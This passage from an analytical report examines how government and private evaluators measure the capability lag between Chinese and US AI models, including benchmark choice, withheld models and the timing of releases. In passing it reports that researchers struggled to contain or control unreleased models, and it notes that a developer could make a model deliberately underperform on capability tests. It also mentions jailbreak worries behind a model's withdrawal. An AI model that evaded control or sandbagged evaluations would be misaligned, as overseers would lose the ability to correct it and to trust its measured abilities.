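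The same unevenness had appeared in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025. It scored 93.1 percent on the SMT mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8, and was within a point of the best US model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, it solved 40 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but did not estimate how many months it lagged behind US models. Any single figure for the gap would have averaged near-equal scores in mathematics with a wide difference in hacking.

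CAISI's version of item response theory assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. Because these models are stronger in some fields than in others, GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage is an average that will be too low for some kinds of work and too high for others.

### A government body grading a rival

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the controls on chip exports to China and so has a stake in how large the measured gap is. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check CAISI's results.

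CAISI took several steps that partly answer this. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well. It ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and gave all the models the same agent program and computation limits. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

Fixing the tests beforehand stops an evaluator from picking them after seeing the results, but the evaluator can still choose a set that favours one side. CAISI knew from earlier evaluations that Chinese models were weakest at hacking and agent work. It also had good reasons to test those skills, since the US government worries about cyberattacks and companies increasingly use models as agents. The GPQA-Diamond check shows that V4 was answering questions properly, but not that V4 performed as well as it could on long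 tasks with CAISI's agent program.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a partial outside check, although it is a close partner of CAISI. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier, a lag within the range DeepSeek had claimed for reasoning. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when new.

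UK AISI gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. It also thought its methods slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tuned its setup to them. Still, like CAISI, it found that V4 was further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

CAISI's choice of a US model for its cost comparison also deserves scrutiny. It excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a token is a short piece of text, and developers charge by the token), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

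CAISI's scores for the two models are close, at 800 and 749 points. But filtering out expensive models removes the comparison in which V4 looks best. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5 and found that a task both models solved reliably cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with V4. The two results are not directly comparable because the prices and tasks differed, but a foreign buyer would draw a very different conclusion if told that V4 costs, at best, about half as much as a US model rather than one forty-fifth as much.

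CAISI also measures things other than capability. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English) and how few people had downloaded the model. It is reasonable for a US agency to study these things, but they show that CAISI chooses its questions with US policy in mind.

Lutnick's claim in September 2025 that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" went further than CAISI's data. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V3.1, one of the models he was describing, trailed GPT-5 badly in hacking, solving 40 percent of Cybench tasks to GPT-5's 73.5 percent. It trailed only slightly in general knowledge, scoring 89.0 on MMLU-Pro to GPT-5's 89.8. CAISI published its 2026 findings on V4 and Kimi K3 without any comment from Lutnick.

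### A new model and a new set of tests

CAISI's next major evaluation covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model on par with GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability, and with Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking. CAISI's estimate of how far the best Chinese model it had tested lagged behind US models thus fell from eight months to six.

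But the tests had changed. The results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and CAISI had added ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The two Chinese models scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used to test both. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 an estimated 32 percent.

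If GLM-5.2 had only matched V4, its lag would have been about ten months, because GPT-5 was ten months old by then. The two models' scores seem too similar to explain a six-month lag. GLM-5.2's better hacking results probably explain some of the improvement, and the new selection of tests may explain some of the rest. Treating the two lags as a trend would require scoring both models on the same benchmarks.

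Small differences in procedure also affected the scores. CAISI's mathematics prompts included an instruction, taken from Z.ai, on how to lay out the answer. Without that instruction, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. This drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best US model on any of the three mathematics tests.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. As with V4, the developer's public tests and CAISI's held-out test matched the model to US models of different ages.

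### Kimi K3: several gaps in one month

Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tests made up 24 of the 35. None covered hacking or long documents, and none was a demanding test of advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's run of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

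K3 also did well on tests that Moonshot had not chosen. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second, behind Fable 5, on a private test of long office assignments, and first on a test of automating business software. Moonshot could not have trained on the private test's questions, so that result counts against the idea that Chinese models do well only on public benchmarks.

The firm's composite index, on which K3 came third, gives 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short coding problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of item response theory that also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 calculated K3's lag on both indexes, using a preliminary estimate of K3's Epoch score. One method compared K3 with the US models just above and below it, and the other compared trend lines for the US and China.

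| Index | Lag from neighbouring US models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

One analyst made four estimates of K3's lag within days of its release, and they ranged from five weeks to six months. Trend lines give steadier estimates because they smooth out the jumps between models, but they would also understate a sudden Chinese advance. All the estimates leave out models that US companies had not released, a problem the next section discusses.

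The two indices also lead to different forecasts. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake US ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch's. CAISI's chart from May had shown a similar trend to Epoch's, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarized its result as a gap that was growing over time. In hacking, by contrast, UK AISI found that the lag of open-weight models had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in 2026. Officials can therefore find respectable evidence both that China is catching up and that it is not.

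All the figures so far measure how long ago US models reached the Chinese model's present level. A lag can also be measured forward, as the time Chinese models will need to reach the present US level, and this is longer if the US frontier has recently jumped. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. This forecast is less certain than a backward measurement, but it may be more useful to a government estimating how long it has to prepare.

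In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz less formally estimated the gap at a minimum of four months, and most likely six. He thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and noted that all its scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests.

### What the government test of Kimi K3 covered

Like Sacks, other public figures drew conclusions from K3's coding rankings before any government had published a test. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reported that within a day the investor Vinod Khosla had blamed immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus had questioned a trillion dollars of American spending on AI.

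The joint British and American assessment of 23 July tested only hacking, so it could not settle the wider question. UK AISI and CAISI said the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests, whereas other models' overall scores came from more tasks in more areas of hacking.

K3's overall score comes from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and scores more the further it gets, with the highest level being the ability to run any code on the target. K3 never reached that level, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The most reliable US models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

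Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The evaluators did not name those US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Without the names, readers cannot convert the 44-point gap into a lead in months from the published scores alone.

Six days earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2's rivals. Opus 4.8, released seven weeks before K3, had scored 38.1 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. These scores are only roughly comparable with K3's, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in the first set of results and 24.4 in the second, but K3 was probably within about 10 points of Opus 4.8. K3's score can fairly be described as either far behind the best US models or somewhat behind a US model seven weeks older.

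The evaluators also switched off the US models' outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full ability. That is the right choice for comparing what each country can build, but it overstates the difference for ordinary users, who get the US models with their safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered an explanation for K3's weakness in hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. The explanation also may not apply to Chinese models in general, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the US frontier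 in hacking than overall.

UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as V4 and GLM-5.2 once its parameters were public. Moonshot has since released them, according to TechInformed. But the joint assessment was still labelled preliminary after an update on 12 August, and no fuller official evaluation appears to have followed by early December. The US government's public evidence on K3, one of the most discussed Chinese models of the year, therefore covers only one field.

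### SuperCLUE and the Chinese view

Chinese organisations also publish comparisons. SuperCLUE, one of the best known, tests models in Chinese and describes itself as an independent third-party evaluator. Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* examined SuperCLUE's report for October 2024, which is now useful mainly as an example of method.

Testing in Chinese is a choice comparable to CAISI's emphasis on hacking. It makes sense for Chinese users, but it probably favours Chinese developers, who have more reason to train their models for the language. In SuperCLUE's humanities tests, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o scored 77.10 and the best Chinese models scored 76.96. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Chinese ones averaged 7.14 points more than foreign ones.

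SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator, ranked OpenAI's o1-preview first in science and technical subjects and reported that the model's release had widened the overall US–China gap to 8.19 percent. It also found that American models led in difficult reasoning, even in Chinese. An American evaluator called the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in the world. Neither evaluator would likely have published these findings if it had only wanted to favor its own country's models. The findings make both more credible, but they do not show that either chose a neutral set of tests.

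SuperCLUE's boldest claim was that Chinese open-source models led the world. The Jamestown Foundation treated it as an example of the risks of measuring AI "leadership", since countries value different skills and evaluators tend to measure what they value. The claim rested on Chinese-language tests, so it was weak evidence of how the models would perform in English. CAISI used different tests and has the opposite national interest, but its July 2026 verdict on GLM-5.2 supports a similar claim about that later model.

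## Withheld models and unpublished results

CAISI and SuperCLUE can rank only the models they can run. A published lag leaves out the models AI companies never release and the results they never publish. Economists have studied what an observer should conclude when information is withheld, mostly in cases where a firm decides what to tell investors.

### Why silence usually looks like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that almost nobody can gain by staying silent under certain conditions, including that disclosure is free and that observers can verify whatever a party discloses. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the later work on these "persuasion games", in which sellers try to influence buyers by giving them verifiable information.

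Suppose developers' scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and only those above 90 publish. Observers then expect a silent developer to have scored about 45, the average of the rest, so any silent developer above 45 would look better by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent drops to 22.5, so those above 22.5 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

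Publishing usually costs something, though. A detailed result may help competitors, and outside testing takes time and money. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the standard model with a fixed cost. Let the cost be 10 points, and suppose that everyone below some score t stays silent. Observers rate a silent developer at t/2, the average of that group. A developer with a score of exactly t ends up with t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and it must be indifferent between the two:

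t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

A developer with 15 would keep 5 after subtracting the cost, so it stays silent and gets a rating of 10. A developer with 30 would keep 20, so it publishes. Silence is still a sign of weakness, but a developer with 19 now looks the same as one with 2. The threshold is twice the cost, so a cost of 30 would keep everyone below 60 silent. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody gains by publishing.

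Silence is also harder to interpret when observers don't know whether a result exists. If half of all developers have no result to publish, the same lecture's equations imply that those with results below about 41 will stay silent even when publishing is free, because they can pass for developers with no result.

Companies are more candid than these models predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. DeepSeek likewise volunteered that V4 trailed the leading AI models.

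### When the strongest stay silent

In the models discussed so far, the best developers always publish unless the cost of disclosure is so high that nobody does. Smith describes an exception, a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of the model's equilibria, only firms with moderate results disclose them.

The earlier example can show this if publishing still reduces a developer's payoff by 10, but publishing a score above 80 also leads a rival government to tighten export controls, which reduces the payoff by another 50. Even a developer with a score of 100 would then keep only 40 by publishing. If the top group stays silent along with everyone below t, the average score among the silent is (t²/2 + 20 × 90)/(t + 20). Setting this equal to t − 10 gives t ≈ 54, so observers rate a silent developer at about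 44, which is more than any developer in the top group would keep by publishing.

Only developers who score between 54 and 80 publish their results. About 27 percent of the silent ones (20/74) score above 80, so the rival can no longer treat silence as a sign of weakness. It might tighten controls on silent developers too, just as opponents in Slantchev's model sometimes arm as a precaution. The strongest developers would then no longer have a reason to withhold their results.

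Publishing good news can also help competitors directly, because a large gain from a new training method shows rivals that the method is worth trying. A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know how its audience will react, which is the reason given in the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. For example, a Chinese laboratory may withhold a high score if it can't tell whether Washington will see it as a threat or as proof that controls have failed.

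Another reason the unraveling argument fits unreleased AI models poorly is that outsiders can't rerun a benchmark on a model they can't use. A company's score for such a model is therefore closer to one of Fearon's costless announcements than to a verifiable disclosure.

### How withholding changes a published lag

A lag based on released models depends on how long each side keeps a finished model before releasing it. Suppose US developers reach some level of capability in January but release a model at that level only in May. Chinese developers reach the level 11 months after the Americans, in December, and release their model a month later. Observers see releases in May and the following January, and report a lag of eight months. In general,

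public lag = true lag + months China holds models back − months the US does.

The same public lag of eight months is compatible with very different true lags:

| Chinese holding time | US holding time | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 4 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |

Release delays do not affect the public lag if they are equal on both sides, but a change in only one side's delay does. If US companies began holding models for four months instead of one, the lag would shrink by three months without any Chinese progress. If they stopped releasing stronger models altogether, Chinese developers, now eight months behind, would catch up with the public frontier in about eight months at their current pace, even if unreleased US models had moved further ahead.

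A holding time starts only when a model is finished. If a laboratory spends months repairing a failed training run, those months are part of the true lag, because the laboratory does not yet have the capability. Outside observers cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is having trouble with training or withholding a finished model.

The US government can see more of these withheld models and results than other readers can. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. An American official may therefore know that a published lag is too short, while a Chinese official reading the same figure has to guess. Fearon's theory requires this kind of private information.

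### Models that US companies keep to themselves

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model seemed more powerful than Mythos, then the company's best. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

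Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. That is a plausible reason for withholding the model, and it involves no strategy towards governments. A company may also lack the chips to offer an expensive model to millions of customers. Anthropic described the model in a public report, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had wanted to hide its strength from Beijing.

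The company also wrote that its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in its models' capabilities, so some of the missing results may not exist in useful form even inside the company.

By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said researchers had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

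These sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. None estimated the gap in months. But there is other evidence that the gap is real. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, it is much better evidence than an unverifiable score, though it shows what people and a model achieved together, in one field.

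Safety is the best-documented reason for holding these models back. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The commercial incentives are mixed. A company earns nothing directly from a model it doesn't sell, and some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. But reports of astonishing secret models may attract investors, and an internal model can speed up the company's own research without giving competitors any outputs to copy.

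The companies have published some evidence about internal progress, including the pretraining loss records examined in a later section. These records don't show when each internal model reached a given level of capability, and an outsider would need those dates to calculate the US holding time.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to two models it had already released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the directive, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

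The two models have the same underlying capabilities. Fable has stronger safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos is for selected organisations. The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

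In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

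Security is the most direct explanation for the withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quoted an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. This would explain why the government let selected American organisations regain access first, but not why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

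Political hostility may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, pointed to this history in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* but accepted that the action itself may have been legitimate.

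Nothing suggests that Washington wanted to make US AI look weaker. Observers already knew about the models, so withdrawing them did not change the starting date for measuring a lag, though it could have changed a comparison of what customers could buy that month. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad.

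### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind to an American company. OpenAI began a preview for around 20 government-approved companies on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests, the administration gave its permission on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

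This case is unusual because the length of the government's delay is known. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that the company had planned an open launch that day, so the request delayed general access by 13 days, or about 0.4 months. Dating GPT-5.6 from its broad release instead of its preview would shorten the calculated lag by the same amount. The difference hardly matters to an eight-month lag, but it is about a third of the 1.2 to 1.6 months that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3 on one index.

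OpenAI also held back some results. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave scores for coding, biology and cybersecurity and promised a fuller set at the broad release. For almost two weeks, most outsiders had only the scores OpenAI had chosen and could not run the model to check them. But OpenAI announced the restriction and the reason for it, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. It also published record coding scores the same day, which a government trying to hide American progress would not have allowed.

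The two episodes could lead to future US models being withheld for longer. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress argued that companies now knew what might happen if they refused a "voluntary" request. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did, bodies such as UK AISI could lose early access, and fewer people outside the US government could check what US companies had.

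OpenAI voluntarily slowed its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, its own category for the most serious risks. On 1 September OpenAI said that it had. The company planned to release Astra broadly soon but to give its strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers at first. A test of the public version would therefore understate US hacking ability.

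Safety concerns are a good explanation for the Astra delay, but a commercial motive could also explain it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to reassure governments about risk while convincing investors ahead of their IPOs that their businesses were growing fast.

### DeepSeek's delays and closed Chinese models

DeepSeek became known for long silences after the success of R1 in January 2025. Many people expected a successor, R2, that spring, but it did not appear. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that persistent technical problems had kept it from completing a training run on the Huawei chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

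If that report is right, the delay came mainly from hardware problems that followed from a political decision. In that case, the delay was part of China's true lag, because DeepSeek had no finished model to withhold. It would also be a poor example of feigned weakness, since the officials were trying to make China less dependent on American chips.

The wait for V4 is harder to explain. Thorbecke (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s Uproar Elevates DeepSeek*, wrote in early March that false rumours had predicted a release over the Lunar New Year and that the industry was still waiting. V4 came out in April. Only rumours had set the earlier date, so missing it is not evidence of a delay. DeepSeek could have been struggling with chips, improving a model not yet good enough to impress customers, or checking its safety. It could also have been waiting for a convenient moment before the May summit, a possibility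 the next section discusses.

The true lag depends on why a release was delayed. If DeepSeek had withheld a finished model for two of the eight months in CAISI's estimate, and US companies had released theirs at once, the true lag would have been six months. If it had spent those two months fixing a training run, the true lag would have been eight.

Some Chinese companies keep the parameters of their best models private. Alibaba, for example, released many open-weight Qwen models but offered its flagship Qwen3-Max in 2025 only through its own services. Customers and evaluators could still use and test the model, so Alibaba had not withheld its capability in the way Anthropic withheld Model 2. The obvious motive is commercial, because a company can charge for access to a model that nobody else can run. Private parameters also make it harder for users to remove safeguards, and a company could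 keep them private for either reason without a diplomatic plan.

Some estimates of the lag, such as Mozilla's, leave out closed models. If a closed Chinese model was better than all the open-weight ones, the lag for China as a whole was shorter than these estimates suggest.

The Chinese government also limits what companies can release at home. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes government vetting of models, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. These checks could lengthen the time Chinese companies hold models before release. But they mainly target what chatbots tell the public, so they are weak evidence that Beijing delays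 models to influence foreign estimates of its strength.

### Staying below a regulatory threshold

Regulation can give a developer a reason to make a model look smaller or weaker than it is. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, a general-purpose model was presumed to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

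6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and cross it. A developer near the limit might stop training early, or leave some of the work out of its count. Stopping early is legal and the reported figure is accurate, while leaving work out makes the figure false. The developer could also make up for the lost training by letting the model spend more computation on each answer. Reported training computation would then be a worse guide to ability than it was before the rule.

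Regulators could look for an unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, as economists look for clusters of incomes just below a tax bracket. A cluster would suggest that developers were responding to the rule, but it would not show whether they had built smaller models or misreported larger ones.

Capability thresholds create a similar incentive because developers often run the tests themselves. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". It concluded that the model had not crossed the company's critical cyber threshold. A developer that wanted this result could test less thoroughly. OpenAI later announced that Astra had crossed the same threshold, a finding that delayed the product, which suggests that the company does not always understate its models' capabilities.

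A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform on a test, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

Withholding models can also shift regulatory thresholds. The Center for American Progress says the secret US framework covers models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If officials judged "most advanced" from public releases alone, a leading company that withheld a strong model would keep the threshold below the true frontier, and the rules could reach weaker competitors that would otherwise fall outside them.

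## Whether releases are timed to political events

A company can choose when to announce a finished model, and an agency can choose when to announce its test results. Waiting a week can change who is paying attention, even though the score stays the same. If a Chinese company announces a breakthrough while an American official is in Beijing, many people will take it as a message.

Commentators have suspected deliberate timing in both countries. The last column of this table gives any evidence of intent other than the release date.

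| Date | Announcement | Political event | Gap | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Aug 2023 | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone | US commerce secretary's visit to China | During the visit | Huawei reportedly brought the launch forward |
| 26 Nov 2024 | Huawei's Mate 70 phone | New US chip curbs, reportedly due that week | Same week | None |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Trump's inauguration | 13 hours before | Disputed |
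| 5 Aug 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight models | US AI Action Plan | 13 days after | None; the project was older than the plan |
| 18 Sept 2025 | Huawei's chip roadmap | Trump–Xi phone call | 1 day before | None; Huawei's annual conference |
| 23 Apr 2026 | White House memo on distillation | Beijing summit | 21 days before | None, but officials controlled the date |
| 24 Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Beijing summit | 20 days before | None |
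| 1 May 2026 | CAISI's evaluation of V4 | Beijing summit | 13 days before | None; a week after V4's release |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | 1 day before | Moonshot had a stand there |
| 8 Sept 2026 | US advisory naming six Chinese companies | Washington summit | 16 days before | None, but officials controlled the date |

The apparent pattern in these ten cases may come from how they were selected. People noticed these announcements because they came close to political events, and the table leaves out all the releases that did not.

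### How many matches chance would produce

Suppose 12 political events a year matter, and a release counts as a match if it comes within three days of one. If the seven-day windows don't overlap, they cover 12 × 7 = 84 days, or 23 percent of the year. Twenty releases on random dates that year would then produce 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 matches on average. The chance of no match is 0.77²⁰, or about half a percent, so at least one release would almost certainly look suspiciously timed by chance.

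Releases fall on the same day as political events by chance more often than people might expect. If a year has 12 days with political events, those days make up 3.3 percent of the year, and the chance that at least one of 20 randomly timed releases lands on one of them is about 49 percent.

Twelve events is also a low count. Trump and Xi had three meetings scheduled for 2026 alone, and a full list would add elections, ministers' visits, trade talks, new export rules and China's annual parliamentary session. Observers also accept longer gaps between a release and an event. DeepSeek V4 came out 20 days before the Beijing summit. If a release counts as a match anywhere from 20 days before an event to the day itself, twelve events would cover up to 252 days, or 69 percent of the year, and about 14 of 20 randomly timed releases would match. Only four of the ten cases clearly meet the seven-day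 rule: the Mate 60 Pro, R1, Huawei's roadmap and Kimi K3.

Real release dates are not random, because companies and governments plan around the same calendar. Suppose commercial habits put 15 of the 20 releases in a half-year that also contains 10 of the 12 events. The expected number of matches then rises from 4.6 to about 6.1, even though no company timed a release to a political event.

### What better evidence would look like

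An internal message about the release date would be the most direct evidence. Proof that the company held back a finished model until the event would also help, as would proof that the planned date moved closer to the event after the company learned of it.

A statistical test could show that some releases are timed, though not which ones. Before looking for matches, a researcher would have to choose the events, the releases and how close together the two must fall to count as a match. Nine or more matches among 20 randomly timed releases would happen only about 2.5 percent of the time, so nine would be suspicious. To allow for commercial habits, the researcher could also compare the releases with another year's political calendar, because holidays and trade fairs fall at about the same time each year but most summits and visits don't.

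Twenty releases are too few to test reliably whether developers time them to political events. If developers deliberately timed a fifth of their releases, the share that matched an event would rise from 23 to 38 percent, but a sample of 20 would reach the nine matches needed to detect this only about 35 percent of the time. A similar test with 100 releases would detect the timing about 95 percent of the time. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the argument still depends on individual cases.

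### Huawei's Mate 60 Pro

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale without warning while Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, was travelling between Beijing and Shanghai. Her department administers the sanctions that had cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and the phone seemed to contain an advanced chip made in China. According to TechCentral, many people in China thought Huawei had timed the release to coincide with her visit. An account affiliated with a state television station posted a photo of Raimondo watermarked as taken with a Mate 60 Pro.

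Unlike the other Chinese releases, the Mate 60 Pro seems to have come out earlier than planned. Industry observers quoted in Global Times' *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (2023) said Huawei had planned to present the phone in mid-to-late September, and TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* gave 12 September as the launch date. By either date, Huawei started selling it at least two weeks early.

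Huawei had commercial reasons to hurry. The same observers suggested that it wanted a head start on Apple, which was reportedly due to launch its new iPhone on 12 September. Oppo, a Chinese rival, launched a folding phone on 29 August itself, as TechNode (2023) reported. Huawei told the reporter who wrote Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei* that it was celebrating its 100 millionth Mate phone and could not predict when it would reach that number. The reporter found the political explanation more persuasive.

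After Bloomberg reported that Raimondo was upset, China's foreign ministry said the date was Huawei's "own decision", according to Verdict. The ministry would probably have said this whether or not Beijing had chosen the date. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with Bill Bishop that the launch was an "orchestrated snub", arguing that state media would never have celebrated it if Beijing had disapproved. But the celebration shows only that Beijing was pleased afterwards, which it could have been without arranging the date.

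ChinaTalk also suggested that Huawei may have rushed the phone out to persuade China's leaders to keep paying for advanced chipmaking through a new $40 billion fund. Publicity was risky, though. The chipmaker SMIC kept quiet when it first produced chips of this kind, and reports about them in the summer of 2022 helped bring about that October's export controls.

It seems fairly likely that Huawei meant the early launch as a gesture at Raimondo, though competition with Apple could explain the timing by itself. Observers might also have read a political motive into a September launch, because Huawei's autumn event that year fell on 25 September, two years to the day after its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, came home from detention in Canada.

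### DeepSeek R1 and Trump's inauguration

DeepSeek released R1 around noon Beijing time on 20 January 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. That was about 11 p.m. on 19 January in Washington, roughly 13 hours before Trump took the oath of office.

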